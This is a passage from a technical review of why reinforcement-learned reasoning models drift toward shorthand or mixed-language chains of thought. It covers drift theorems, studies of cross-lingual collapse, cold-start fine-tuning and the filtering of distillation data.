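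A rough calculation suggests how long chance can outweigh a real association between a word and accuracy. If "lantern" appears in three of eight answers and has no connection with accuracy, its push from one group of answers has a standard deviation of about 1.5. Random pushes partly cancel, so their typical total grows with the square root of the number of groups, while a consistent push grows in direct proportion. A real association that contributes only 0.05 per group would overtake the typical total from chance after about 860 groups, or 27 updates of 32 questions each. After 10,400 updates, the length of R1-Zero's run, the total from the real association would be about 20 times the typical total from chance.

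The calculation assumes that the word's frequency and its association with accuracy stay the same, which they wouldn't in a real run. Still, it suggests that chance matters most for rare words and short runs. In long runs, even a weak association with accuracy should matter more than chance.

### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller take a more abstract approach and ask how far a model could drift in principle. They define the language drift of a model π as

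$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{KL}\left(P^{(HL)}(\cdot \mid x)\;\|\;\pi(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

Here x is a question, and P^(HL) gives the probability that a human would write each possible combination of chain of thought and answer. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure behind the KL penalty. For one question it is

$$D_{KL}(P\;\|\;\pi) = \sum_{z,y} P(z,y)\,\ln\frac{P(z,y)}{\pi(z,y)}$$

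where z is the chain of thought and y is the answer. The result is in *nats*, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. It is zero if the model writes each combination exactly as often as humans do, and it becomes large if the model almost never writes something that humans write fairly often. Nobody can calculate P^(HL) in practice, so Sullivan and Koller treat it as fixed but unknown.

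Their first theorem is that RLVR permits unlimited drift. They count any sequence of models as an RLVR run if the expected reward never falls. For each question, they take the chain of thought that a human would be least likely to write and imagine a model that always writes it and then gives the correct answer. They mix this model with the starting model, giving it half the weight, then two thirds, then three quarters, and so on. The expected reward never falls, because the imagined model is always correct. But the probability of every other chain of thought shrinks towards zero, so the drift grows without limit.

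Sullivan and Koller's second theorem puts a finite limit on how far supervised fine-tuning can move a model from human text. They assume that the model's fit to its example texts never gets worse during training, so the KL divergence between the examples and the model can't grow beyond its starting value. The divergence between human text and the examples doesn't change. KL divergences can't simply be added like distances, but the proof shows that these two are enough to bound the drift.

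That ceiling may be very high. It depends on the largest ratio between a text's probability among humans and its probability among the examples. If humans write a certain solution 1% of the time and the examples would contain it only once in a billion times, the largest ratio is at least 10 million. The examples may also be strange themselves, and a model that copies them well will then be strange too. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a particular SFT run can drift further than a particular RLVR run.

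Their third theorem is that any cap on drift also caps the reward. The model with the highest possible reward always gives the answer most likely to be correct. Humans sometimes make mistakes, so this model gives zero probability to some things that humans write, which makes its drift infinite. Mixing a little of this model into the best model within the cap produces a model that earns more reward. The mixture must exceed the cap, because otherwise the original model wouldn't have been the best one within it.

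### Why high drift needn't mean unreadable text

The proofs are sound, but the definition also counts changes that most readers wouldn't call language drift. Suppose there are two good ways to explain a solution in English and humans use each half the time. A model that always writes fluent English but uses one of them with probability 0.999 has a drift of 2.76 nats. At 0.999999 the drift is 6.21 nats, and it goes to infinity as the probability of the other explanation approaches zero.

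The first proof therefore works just as well if the imagined model always writes the clearest explanation a human could give. RLVR may narrow a model's range of expression in this way. According to *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), it can suppress correct but less general ways of expressing a solution, because training favors those that succeed more often than the alternatives. An approach that works 60% of the time loses ground if the model's average is 80%. The model's reasoning would then become more repetitive and get a higher drift score without becoming harder to read.

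The definition can also give a low drift score to a model that often writes unreadable text. If a model writes gibberish in half of its answers and matches human text exactly in the other half, every human solution is half as likely as it is in human writing, so the drift is about ln 2, or 0.69 nats. With gibberish in nine answers out of ten, the drift is about 2.30 nats, still lower than the 2.76 for the fluent model that nearly always uses the same explanation. The formula averages over what humans write, so leaving out human text raises the score much more than adding text that no human would write.

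The first theorem's finding that the divergence is unbounded depends partly on the direction in which Sullivan and Koller measure it. They assume a finite vocabulary, a maximum length, and a human distribution that gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. Under those assumptions, the divergence would have a finite maximum if the two distributions were reversed. But that maximum would be enormous, and a reward for correct answers still wouldn't require the chain of thought to stay close to human writing.

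The third theorem is weaker evidence of a conflict between readability and performance than it may appear. Suppose humans answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a model writes the same chains of thought as they do but answers correctly 99% of the time. Its drift is 0.14 nats. If its accuracy improves to 99.99%, the drift rises to 0.60 nats, even though the wording of its reasoning hasn't changed. In this example, capping drift at 0.60 nats would cause one wrong answer in 10,000.

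Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers, but they argue that it still counts as language drift, particularly on problems that humans usually get wrong. If a model writes the same faulty reasoning as humans but follows it with correct answers, the reasoning no longer means what it used to, which would be a serious problem for anyone reading it.

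But the model can also write solutions like those of the few humans who succeed. If one human attempt in 1,000 succeeds and the model writes like those humans 99.9% of the time, its drift is about 6.9 nats, yet a reader who knows the subject could follow every line.

None of this shows that drift is harmless or that readable text is always good enough. Some private notation may work better than English on some tasks. The theorems don't establish whether such tasks exist or, as Sullivan and Koller acknowledge, how much reward a model would lose by avoiding the notation. Their experiments don't test the third theorem. They write that RLVR "does not in itself" cause drift.

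### Why the starting point matters

Sullivan and Koller contrast their theorems with *RL's Razor*, a hypothesis from Shenfeld and colleagues. As Sullivan and Koller summarise it, reinforcement learning is biased toward solutions with a small KL divergence from the starting model. If so, a model that begins with readable reasoning should usually keep it, even though many models with unreadable reasoning would earn the same reward.

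GRPO also tends to favor the style a model already uses most, because the model learns only from answers it has written itself. Suppose it writes a plain, correct solution in 10% of its attempts and an odd but equally correct one in 0.1%. The plain solution gets reinforced about 100 times as often. As it becomes more common, more of the groups of answers that GRPO compares are entirely correct, and the model learns nothing from those groups. The odd solution will probably never catch up unless it works better or the plain one fails on other questions.

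Redwood Research's *behavioural selection model* makes the same point more generally. The patterns of thinking an AI ends up with depend on which ones lead to behaviour that training selects, and on how likely each was beforehand. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives some evidence from actual training. It predicts how common a behaviour will become during reinforcement learning from how common it was after SFT and how much better it scored than the alternatives. Using only measurements from before reinforcement learning, plus a learning constant fitted to one earlier run, this method could predict whether a misbehaviour would spread or decline under different reward functions. The report studied misbehaviour, so the method might not work as well for vocabulary.

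The report uses a *replicator equation*, a formula from population biology for how the shares of competing variants change over time. In its simplest form, a behaviour with a constant advantage gains the same amount in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between its probability and the probability of everything else) at each step. A behaviour that starts in one in 1,000 answers then takes about three times as long to reach half of all answers as one that starts in one in ten. Under GRPO, the rarer behaviour could take even longer, because it would be missing from about 98% of groups of 16 answers. Two models can therefore get the same reward for the same habit but show it at quite different rates when training stops.

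RL's Razor concerns distance from the starting model, so it doesn't guarantee readable text. If the base model already mixes languages or writes in fragments, the trained model can stay close to it and still be hard to read. Some tasks may also have no solution close to the starting model. Sullivan and Koller suggest that drift arises mainly on these tasks, as a side effect of the model discovering new behaviour.

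R1 and o3 both learned to reason through reinforcement learning, but R1 stayed much more readable. If both were rewarded for correct answers, that reward can't explain the difference. The explanation must involve something that varied between the runs: the model and examples they started from, the tasks, the amount and settings of reinforcement learning, or other rewards that affected the text. Chance might decide which odd word a run picks up, but o3 and GPT-5 both use "overshadow" and "illusions", and two independent runs would be unlikely to pick up the same words by chance.

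## The languages and note-taking styles the base model learned

Base models learn from web text that includes hurried notes, half-finished solutions and messages between people who share two languages, as well as edited prose. Reinforcement learning could make a model's reasoning look strange just by making one of these styles more frequent. On this *human-shorthand hypothesis*, clipped or mixed-language reasoning is a kind of text people already write, not a new language developed during training.

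If training had optimised a new language for solving problems, that language should be efficient for a model, whereas shorthand borrowed from people should keep human quirks, including ones that don't help a model.

### Shorthand in DeepSeek V3.2

1a3orn looked for such quirks in V3.2's answers to puzzles about the order of events named after animals. A program can generate these puzzles endlessly, so the model had almost certainly never seen the ones 1a3orn used. As the reasoning got longer and more clipped, forms of "to be" became rarer and lists like "1, 2, 3, 4" turned into "1,2,3,4".

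Some of V3.2's abbreviations would save a person effort when writing by hand, but they don't save the model tokens. "Dog" is one token, while "Dg" is two. "Fish" is also one token and "Fs" two, while "Cat" and "Ct" are one token each. When 1a3orn wrote out a 92-token passage of V3.2's shorthand in full, it shrank to 89 tokens. This is evidence against V3.2 having invented the shorthand to save tokens, though DeepSeek did train it with a length penalty, which could have encouraged that.

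The occasional Chinese in reasoning models' text has human quirks too. One example contains 也不知到, a typo for 也不知道 ("also don't know"). Many people type Chinese by spelling out the sounds in pinyin, the Latin-alphabet system, and can easily pick 到 instead of 道 because both are pronounced *dào*. Since the model doesn't type this way, it probably learned the mistake from text that people typed.

The typing error is good evidence of where the wording came from, because it has no plausible use. But 1a3orn saw only a few such errors, and people make them in all sorts of casual writing, so they don't show that the model was imitating someone's rough working. The token counts are evidence against a highly optimized code, but not against pressure to be brief. Dropping "is" saves a token, so a length penalty could favor human shorthand. The analysis was also informal. It relied on one type of puzzle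 and some crude measures, and it didn't compare V3.2 with its base model.

Even if the hypothesis is right, the text may still be hard to read. Schoen compares o3's reasoning before safety training to personal notes typed on a phone, which are in English but might mean little to anyone else. Schoen is concerned about semantic drift, which doesn't require a new language. The hypothesis also fits V3.2 much better than o3. 1a3orn expects models to give some words slightly more formal meanings, as people do with jargon, but Schoen says the changes in o3 went well beyond that. The repeated filler words in o3's text also don't look like anyone's notes.

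### Models with known pretraining text

Testing the hypothesis properly requires knowing what data the base model was trained on. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on mathematical text that included three sets of worked solutions, each with a recognisable format. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 use code, while those in OpenMathInstruct2 use ordinary prose. Zhao and colleagues then ran RLVR on school-level math problems.

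A model with 150 million parameters came to write almost all its answers in the TinyGSM format within a single pass through the training questions, which was also when its accuracy improved most. Models pretrained on other mixtures of text also converged on one format, though not always the same one. In these experiments, reinforcement learning changed the style of the reasoning by making one existing style dominant.

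It was harder to predict which format a model would end up using. One model started with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but switched to TinyGSM's. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model began with similar shares but settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 format, even though its TinyGSM-style answers were more accurate at the start. Its overall accuracy fell. A larger model, with a billion parameters, switched to prose, which had been its rarest format and not its most accurate. Neither starting frequency nor starting accuracy reliably predicts which format a model will adopt, perhaps because some formats have more room to improve during training.

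These models are tiny by current standards, and switching from code to prose is a much bigger change than dropping a few verbs. Still, the study varied the pretraining text directly, which outsiders can't do with V3.2 or o3.

### Returning to the dominant language

Languages provide another test, because it's easy to see which one a model is using. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes *cross-lingual collapse*, in which a model's reasoning reverts to the main language of its pretraining while its accuracy rises. The experiments used GRPO to train three small instruction-tuned models on GSM8K problems translated into five languages. The reward didn't depend on the language of the reasoning.

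The table gives the share of words in the question's language, before and after training, on translated GSM8K test problems.

| Language of the question | OLMo 2 (1B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 75.8% → 0.3% | 95.5% → 94.1% | 92.3% → 92.9% |
| Japanese | 86.2% → 2.3% | 97.0% → 96.4% | 96.5% → 95.8% |
| Korean | 93.7% → 14.3% | 90.5% → 82.4% | 96.7% → 94.3% |
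| Thai | 81.7% → 1.4% | 94.2% → 84.1% | 87.2% → 8.3% |
| Ukrainian | 75.8% → 0.3% | 82.9% → 0.3% | 98.8% → 99.3% |

OLMo 2, whose pretraining text was mostly English, switched to English in every case. Llama and Qwen had more multilingual training and mostly kept the language of the question. The exceptions don't follow a simple pattern, since Llama switched from Ukrainian but kept Thai, while Qwen did the reverse. The amount of pretraining text in each language may matter, but it can't be the whole explanation, and chance may also play a part.

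Models probably switch to English because their attempts in English are correct more often, so GRPO reinforces them. Llama switched from Ukrainian between about steps 100 and 250, as its accuracy was rising sharply, and it finished 17.1 points more accurate than it started. But Llama also gained 16.3 points on Thai problems while still reasoning mostly in Thai, so a model can improve a lot without switching.

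The base model's dominant language makes a switch more likely, but whether a model switches also depends on details of the run. Qwen kept reasoning in Korean when it trained on GSM8K alone. When the training set also included harder problems, the share of Korean words fell from 94.0% to 14.5%, and accuracy on MATH500, a harder set of test problems, rose from 27.1% to 46.7%. Llama kept about 80% of its words in Ukrainian when the training attempts were slightly less random, but it was about 5 points less accurate. Training on Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English together had a similar effect on its language and lowered its accuracy by 7.4 points.

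### Switching between Chinese and English

In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) studied models that switch between two languages. They gave Qwen and DeepSeek models the MATH500 problems in Chinese and English and counted the answers that switched language at least once, ignoring mathematical notation.

On the Chinese problems, Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-32B switched languages in 14.8% of answers. The version fine-tuned to follow instructions switched in 8.8%, and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, in 77.4%. On English problems, QwQ-32B-Preview switched in only 0.6%. This difference suggests that it tended to reason in English.

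Many of the language switches resemble what bilingual people write. QwQ-32B-Preview used "undefined" in a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero, where the Chinese alternatives are more ambiguous and take an extra token. It also used English names for theorems and English stock phrases such as "Final Answer", which might come from supervised examples. Sometimes it switched languages completely when it was stuck, but it often still failed to solve the problem.

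Li and colleagues think RLVR triggers the mixing, but acknowledge they can't isolate its effect because the reasoning models also had other training. Their DeepSeek results are particularly hard to interpret. R1 switched languages in 27.1% of answers to Chinese problems and R1-Zero in only 10.9%, the opposite of what DeepSeek's own account would suggest. Li and colleagues suggest this might be because they always picked the most likely next token. They also ran the DeepSeek models through OpenRouter, the service that supplied Jose's garbled R1 samples, so the companies hosting the models may have affected the counts.

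More direct evidence comes from checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter model during GRPO training. On English problems, the share of answers that mixed languages rose from 25% at the start to 73% after 800 steps and 100% after 1,800. Mixed answers also scored higher on average than single-language answers at the first four checkpoints, but at 1,200 steps the few remaining single-language answers did better. The sample was small (the percentages are consistent with 64 answers per checkpoint), and so much mixing on English problems is surprising because the larger models did almost none. Mixed answers may also have scored well for another reason, such as being more thorough, in which case the language switches could be useless.

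Models seem to mix languages more on harder problems. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that mixing increased from elementary to high-school to college mathematics, while final answers stayed closer to the language of the question. One would expect this if training puts more pressure on the answer than on the reasoning.

### Whether mixing helps accuracy

Li and colleagues tested this by preventing QwQ-32B-Preview from writing English when it answered Chinese questions. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 points, a statistically significant drop, but its accuracy improved on 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the MATH500 drop may overstate the benefit of switching languages, because blocking a model's preferred word can disrupt its reasoning even if the language doesn't matter.

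They also tested individual language switches by comparing each answer with a version in which the model made the opposite choice at that point. Across 1,859 points on the exam questions, switching turned a wrong answer into a right one 14% of the time and a right answer into a wrong one 9% of the time. In the other 77% of cases, it didn't affect whether the answer was right. Some of the helpful and harmful cases may be due to chance, since changing any word can send a long chain of thought in a new direction. Replacing words with synonyms in the same language would show how often that happens.

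Li and colleagues then trained a small network to predict which switches would help, and used it to guide the model. Accuracy improved by an average of 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 points on the exam questions. The exam test sets had only about 24 questions each, so the 2.9-point gain is less than one extra correct answer per set.

There is better evidence that reasoning entirely in English has a modest advantage. *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) trained nine models with the same recipe, using questions in 11 languages. Some runs rewarded reasoning in English and others in the language of the question. The English runs scored 1.3 to 4.1 points higher, depending on the model. The advantage was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, German, Chinese or Japanese.

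Earlier studies had found drops of 10 points or more when models had to reason in other languages, but those models had little or no training in those languages, which may explain some of the drop. A gap of a few points is still enough for GRPO to favor English over a long run if the model sometimes writes in English. Dobler and colleagues can't show how often this would happen without a language reward, because all their runs had one.

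### The same training on different base models

Few studies run the same RLVR recipe on several base models and also report how readable the reasoning is. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models with GRPO, without first training them on supervised examples. They rewarded only correct answers and used the same training settings for every model, but gave some models simpler prompts and chose problems to suit each model's ability.

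Mistral-7B-v0.1 ended up writing what Zeng and colleagues call "incoherent, mixed-language gibberish". Many of its answers reached the length limit, while for most of the other models fewer than 5% did. Its accuracy on GSM8K still rose from 21.2% to 75.0%. The simpler prompt probably didn't cause the gibberish, because Llama-3.1-8B was also given one and didn't show the same problem. Mistral-Small-24B, from the same company, learned to check its own solutions. These base models behaved very differently, but Zeng and colleagues noticed the gibberish by reading responses and didn't score every model's text for readability.

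Sullivan and Koller measured legibility for three base models, comparing text from RLVR with text from copies given supervised fine-tuning on human solutions. On a summary legibility score covering chains of thought cut off at different points, RLVR text scored 0.24 lower than the fine-tuned copies' text for Llama, 0.17 lower for Gemma (a Google model) and 0.02 higher for Qwen. The results were similar when the RLVR and fine-tuned copies had equal accuracy. The difference between base models might come from the styles each had learned, or from how well each could already do the task.

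### Separating the base model from later examples

It isn't always clear what counts as the base model's own style. Zeng and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5's pretraining included a lot of synthetic data, and that its base models could already follow instructions and reflect on their work. Pretraining had therefore produced some of the behavior that usually comes from supervised fine-tuning. The models in the cross-lingual experiments had also been through later training, so their preference for English may not come from pretraining alone.

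Dobler and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen3 base models regularly reasoned in the language of the question. In most of the finished versions, Chinese was the only language other than English that appeared in at least 2.5% of the reasoning samples for questions in that language. The finished models were presumably pretrained on the same text as the base models, so their stronger preference for English must have come mainly from Alibaba's later training.

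Supervised examples can also shift a model's reasoning into the language of the question. For *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the company Sophea AI fine-tuned finished models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA on a largely Greek dataset. Before fine-tuning, the models reasoned in Greek in none of 1,000 samples. Afterward, they reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time. The Alibaba model's rate stayed at 98.2% after reinforcement learning that rewarded accuracy but not language.

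Llama's Ukrainian reasoning, by contrast, disappeared under a similar reward, possibly because about 16% of Llama's words were already English before training, so GRPO had plenty of English to reinforce. The Greek model rarely wrote English by then and may have had little to gain from it. The best fine-tuned version scored 76.5% on a Greek test, compared with 77.2% for the original model reasoning in another language, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

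Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found in *Select and Improve* that reinforcement learning can select among styles learned from supervised examples, much as it selected among pretraining formats in *Echo Chamber*. They taught versions of a small Qwen model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards or both ways. The version taught both methods learned which one suited each type of puzzle and got at least 95% right. The versions taught only one method levelled off at about 50% or 60%, and none developed a new method.

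This makes it hard to tell where a finished model's style came from. V3.2's human quirks could come from its pretraining text, or from supervised examples written by an earlier model trained on similar text. Similarly, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 might share odd words because they share a base model or because GPT-5 learned from o3's reasoning. Giving the same ordering puzzles to V3.2's base model and to checkpoints from each later training stage would show when the shorthand appeared.

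## Reasoning examples given before reinforcement learning

Developers can change the style a base model picked up in pretraining by training it on reasoning examples before reinforcement learning begins, a step called a cold start. If readable examples set the style permanently, they could explain why some models stay readable while others drift under the same reward.

### How examples could fix the style

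*Native Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the quantity that supervised fine-tuning maximises:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(z_i, y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here N is the number of examples, x_i is the question in example i, z_i is its chain of thought, y_i is its answer, and π_θ is the probability that the model would write z_i and y_i. The logarithm of a text's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, so every word in the chain of thought and answer affects the sum, even an "okay" that has nothing to do with the answer. Fine-tuning on examples therefore trains the wording directly, unlike a reward for correct answers.

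*Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) explains that fine-tuning affects RLVR because RLVR starts from the fine-tuned weights and learns from attempts that the fine-tuned model writes. Suppose a base model mixes languages in 30% of its attempts and a cold start cuts this to 1%. With 16 attempts per question, a typical group would contain about five mixed attempts before the cold start. Afterward, about 85% of groups would contain none, and in those groups GRPO could only compare single-language attempts.

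The other 15% of groups could still matter in a long training run. With 32 questions per update, about five groups in each update would include an attempt that mixes languages. If mixing makes a correct answer even slightly more likely, training can gradually make mixing common again, and a cold start would then only delay drift.

Developers can apparently train a model on examples in an unusual reasoning style, lose accuracy at first, and recover it through reinforcement learning. In *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026), a model with four billion parameters learned from examples to reason in code. The original model averaged 62.9% accuracy with the same kind of tools. Training on the examples lowered this to 48.1%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 78.0%.

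### R1-Zero compared with R1

Of DeepSeek's two models, only R1, the more readable one, was given reasoning examples before reinforcement learning. This comparison is weaker evidence for cold starts than it seems, because DeepSeek describes the difference in readability without measuring it. *DeepSeek-R1* gives benchmark results for R1-Zero, R1 and three versions in between, but none of the benchmarks scores the readability of the reasoning.

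The training also differed in several ways besides the examples.

| | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples | None | Thousands at first, then about 800,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | One run of 10,400 updates | Two stages, the second with 1,700 updates |
| Language-consistency reward | No | Yes |
| Sampling temperature (randomness of the attempts) | 1 | 1, then 0.7 |
| Rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness | No | In the last 400 updates |

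The difference in how much reinforcement learning R1 and R1-Zero received may be larger than it seems. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek applied both rounds of supervised fine-tuning to DeepSeek-V3-Base. If the second round started again from the base model, the finished R1 learned from the first reinforcement learning stage only through that stage's filtered output. Its weights then went through 1,700 reinforcement learning updates, about a sixth as many as R1-Zero's. Before those updates, it was trained to reproduce about 4.3 billion tokens of selected text, two or three times over. R1 might be readable because of the initial cold start or because its last large round of training was on clean text.

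Some of DeepSeek's observations suggest that the initial examples weren't enough to keep the reasoning readable. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, which followed the cold start and included the language reward, DeepSeek still had to discard chaotic and mixed-language reasoning. It also often saw mixed languages during the second stage, especially when the questions were in several languages. It lowered the temperature for that stage because higher temperatures produced incoherent text.

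An experiment on a smaller model gives more direct evidence. DeepSeek used a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the same cold-start data as R1, and ran reinforcement learning for about 5,000 updates. Without a language-consistency reward, the share of words in the intended language gradually fell, though DeepSeek's chart suggests it stayed above about 85%. The cold-start examples therefore didn't keep the language steady by themselves. They may still have slowed the decline, but DeepSeek didn't test a version without them.

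The stage-by-stage results also give some idea of how much the examples hurt performance. On the 2024 AIME, the first intermediate version of R1, which had the cold start, scored 59.0%, well below R1-Zero's 77.9%. DeepSeek attributes this to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning brought the score back to 74.0%, and the finished R1 reached 79.8%. The finished R1 still scored below R1-Zero on two other tests, with 78.8% to 88.1% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad and 71.5% to 75.8% on GPQA-Diamond. DeepSeek suspects that human examples can hold a model back, because people often leave out the checking and reflection that a model needs. But R1's training also differed in other ways, so these gaps don't measure how much making the text readable lowered performance.

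### Qwen3 and models trained on another model's reasoning

Alibaba's larger Qwen3 models also had supervised training before and after reinforcement learning. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba generated the first set of examples with QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model. The company removed responses with wrong answers, heavy repetition, apparent guesses, or "inappropriate language mixing or stylistic shifts". It kept this initial training as small as it could, to leave room for improvement during reinforcement learning.

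The reinforcement learning that followed was short, with only 3,995 problems. The largest model's AIME score rose from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 updates. Alibaba then fine-tuned the model again on a mixture of answers with and without reasoning, and finished with reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, using a model of human preferences for some of the scoring.

Qwen3's second supervised stage may have done less to clean up the reasoning than the one in R1's training. Alibaba had the newly trained model answer the cold-start questions again and kept the acceptable responses as reasoning examples. Alibaba doesn't say whether it reapplied the filters for language and style. If it didn't, any odd habits from reinforcement learning could have passed into the new examples. Qwen3's readable reasoning is weak evidence about cold starts, because 170 reinforcement learning updates may not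 have been enough to change the style much anyway.

Models can also learn to reason without undergoing reinforcement learning themselves, through *distillation*, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. DeepSeek fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on R1's 800,000 examples. Alibaba first trained its small Qwen3 models on the large models' responses, then had each small model write its own text and adjusted its next-token probabilities to match the large model's. This second step corrects the style of the text the small model itself writes, which training on fixed examples can't do.

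Readable reasoning from a distilled model mostly shows that its teacher's selected output was readable. Further reinforcement learning can still make the model's language deteriorate, as happened with the distilled Qwen model in DeepSeek's experiment.

### Teaching models to reason in Greek

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* follows a reasoning style from the training examples that introduced it through a later round of reinforcement learning. Ayoub Kirouane and Christos Petrocheilos of Sophea AI used about 59,000 examples with Greek reasoning and a similar number with Greek answers but no reasoning. When they asked a model to translate English reasoning, it returned tidy summaries, so they had commercial models solve the questions from scratch in Greek and kept the solutions that reached the right answer.

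Before fine-tuning, the Qwen model usually mixed languages when reasoning about Greek questions. Only about a third of the letters in a typical chain of thought were Greek, and the language switched about 16 times per 100 sentences. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found no switches in a sample of the fine-tuned model's reasoning that they labelled by hand. The language of the reasoning also varied much less than accuracy between training runs. Three runs that differed only in their random seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on Greek problems, but a typical chain of thought was entirely Greek in all three.

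When Kirouane and Petrocheilos told an early version of the model to reason in English about Greek questions, it did so in none of 1,000 attempts. They then trained on pairs that matched each Greek problem and its Greek reasoning with the English originals. Four models trained this way almost always reasoned in the language of the question, but they differed a lot in whether they obeyed instructions to use the other language.

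| Original model | Greek reasoning on Greek questions | Obeys "reason in English" on Greek questions | Obeys "reason in Greek" on English questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-OSS-20B | 98.1% | 62.5% | 93.3% |
| Alibaba Qwen3.6-35B | 98.0% | 44.8% | 83.7% |
| NVIDIA Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 98.1% | 0.0% | 92.7% |
| NVIDIA NemotronH-30B | 97.4% | 0.0% | 87.5% |

Kirouane and Petrocheilos can't explain the difference. The examples and training recipe were the same, so something in the original models must affect how firmly a new style takes hold. A single score for language would not have shown this difference, because all four models have nearly identical results in the first column.

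The reinforcement learning experiment used GRPO to train the Qwen version with four different rewards. The plain reward was for correct answers, the requested answer format and finishing within the length limit. The second added a reward for reasoning in the right language, and the third also rewarded obeying instructions about language. The fourth was random, because earlier research had found that even random rewards can improve Qwen models. All four runs used the same questions in the same order.

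| Training | Greek reasoning | Answer line missing | Obeys "reason in English" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 97.98% | 24.1% | 44.8% |
| Random reward | 98.06% | 22.1% | 44.1% |
| Plain reward | 98.22% | 2.5% | 48.8% |
| Plain + language | 98.02% | 5.6% | 45.9% |
| Plain + language + obedience | 98.27% | 2.8% | 53.9% |

Kirouane and Petrocheilos use *fallback* to mean the share of answers without the final line that the prompt asked for, so its drop from 24.1% to 2.5% is a change in format, not a return to English. Reinforcement learning also stopped the model from giving the answer inside the reasoning, which had happened in 3.5% of responses. The reward covered both problems. Training did not remove the Greek, even when the reward ignored language.

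This is the best evidence that a style learned from examples can survive a reward for correct answers. A KL penalty can't explain the result, because the training didn't use one. But the run was tiny, with 16,000 attempts, or about 0.3% as many as R1-Zero's, and about 98% of the model's reasoning on Greek questions was already in Greek when it began. DeepSeek's seven-billion-parameter model drifted gradually over thousands of updates, and the Greek model might have done the same in a longer run. The result also comes from one model and one seed for each reward, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained a small set of added weights rather than the whole network.

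The main measure, the share of Greek letters, also can't detect changes in what words mean. The small sample was labelled by language, but nobody checked whether a person could follow the reasoning.

### Experiments that vary the examples

To test the effect of cold starts cleanly, researchers would fine-tune copies of one base model on the same solutions written in different styles, such as full sentences and clipped notes. They would then train every copy with the same RLVR recipe and measure readability throughout. There doesn't seem to be a published experiment like this. The closest ones vary whether the model gets reasoning examples at all, or measure something other than readability.

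*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that a Qwen3 model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, without first seeing reasoning examples began to reason incoherently and then stopped reasoning altogether, while still receiving its format reward. When the model was trained on reasoning examples first, DAPO produced coherent reasoning. Dr. GRPO, another variant, made the reasoning shorter and shorter after the same examples. Accuracy was about 71% with either algorithm, so a correct forecast didn't require a particular amount of reasoning. This is some evidence that examples help keep reasoning readable, but also that the reinforcement learning that follows still affects its style. Coherence was judged by inspecting the text, not with a legibility score.

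Other experiments measure properties related to readability. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, supervised training before RLVR caused the reasoning to affect the answer more during RLVR and helped an outside reader use it better. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compares training on examples that include reasoning with training on examples that give only answers. Llama models needed the reasoning examples to learn much from scarce or unreliable rewards, and those examples also made their reasoning more faithful. Neither result shows whether the wording stayed close to ordinary prose.

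More often, researchers test a cold start only for its effect on accuracy, and the results conflict. In *Think, Look, and Revise* (2026), a model that answers questions about images scored 83.8% on one test with a cold start and 75.3% without it. *VideoAuto-R1* (2026) reports the opposite for a video model, which scored 64.3% with a cold start and 71.2% without. Differences in the quality of the examples or the abilities of the original models could explain the conflict. Developers can therefore have good reasons unrelated to readability for skipping the cold start, so comparing their finished models would not isolate its effect on style.

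Kirouane and Petrocheilos varied the style of their examples but did not apply reinforcement learning afterwards. They compared the 15,607 solutions with the most checking and backtracking with the same number chosen at random. The resulting models scored 69.5% and 69.0%, a difference far smaller than the variation between seeds. If this holds elsewhere, developers could choose examples for readability without losing much accuracy. But these scores don't indicate which model would have kept its style better under RLVR.

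### How style passes between generations

When developers use an older model's reasoning as examples for a newer one, the newer model can learn any strange habits in that reasoning. Suppose the older model writes an odd word in 1% of its solutions, and solutions with the word are correct 60% of the time, compared with 50% overall. If the developer keeps only correct solutions, 1.2% of them will contain the word. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the new model to write it at about that rate, whether or not it ever helped. Reinforcement learning can make the word even more common, and the next model may be trained on the resulting reasoning.

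Filters catch some habits more easily than others. DeepSeek and Alibaba both checked for repetition and mixed languages, which a program can detect. An oddly used word like o3's "watchers" would pass both checks. DeepSeek also rewrote R1-Zero's solutions, which could have removed subtler oddities. R1 therefore learned from R1-Zero's reasoning without copying much of its style.

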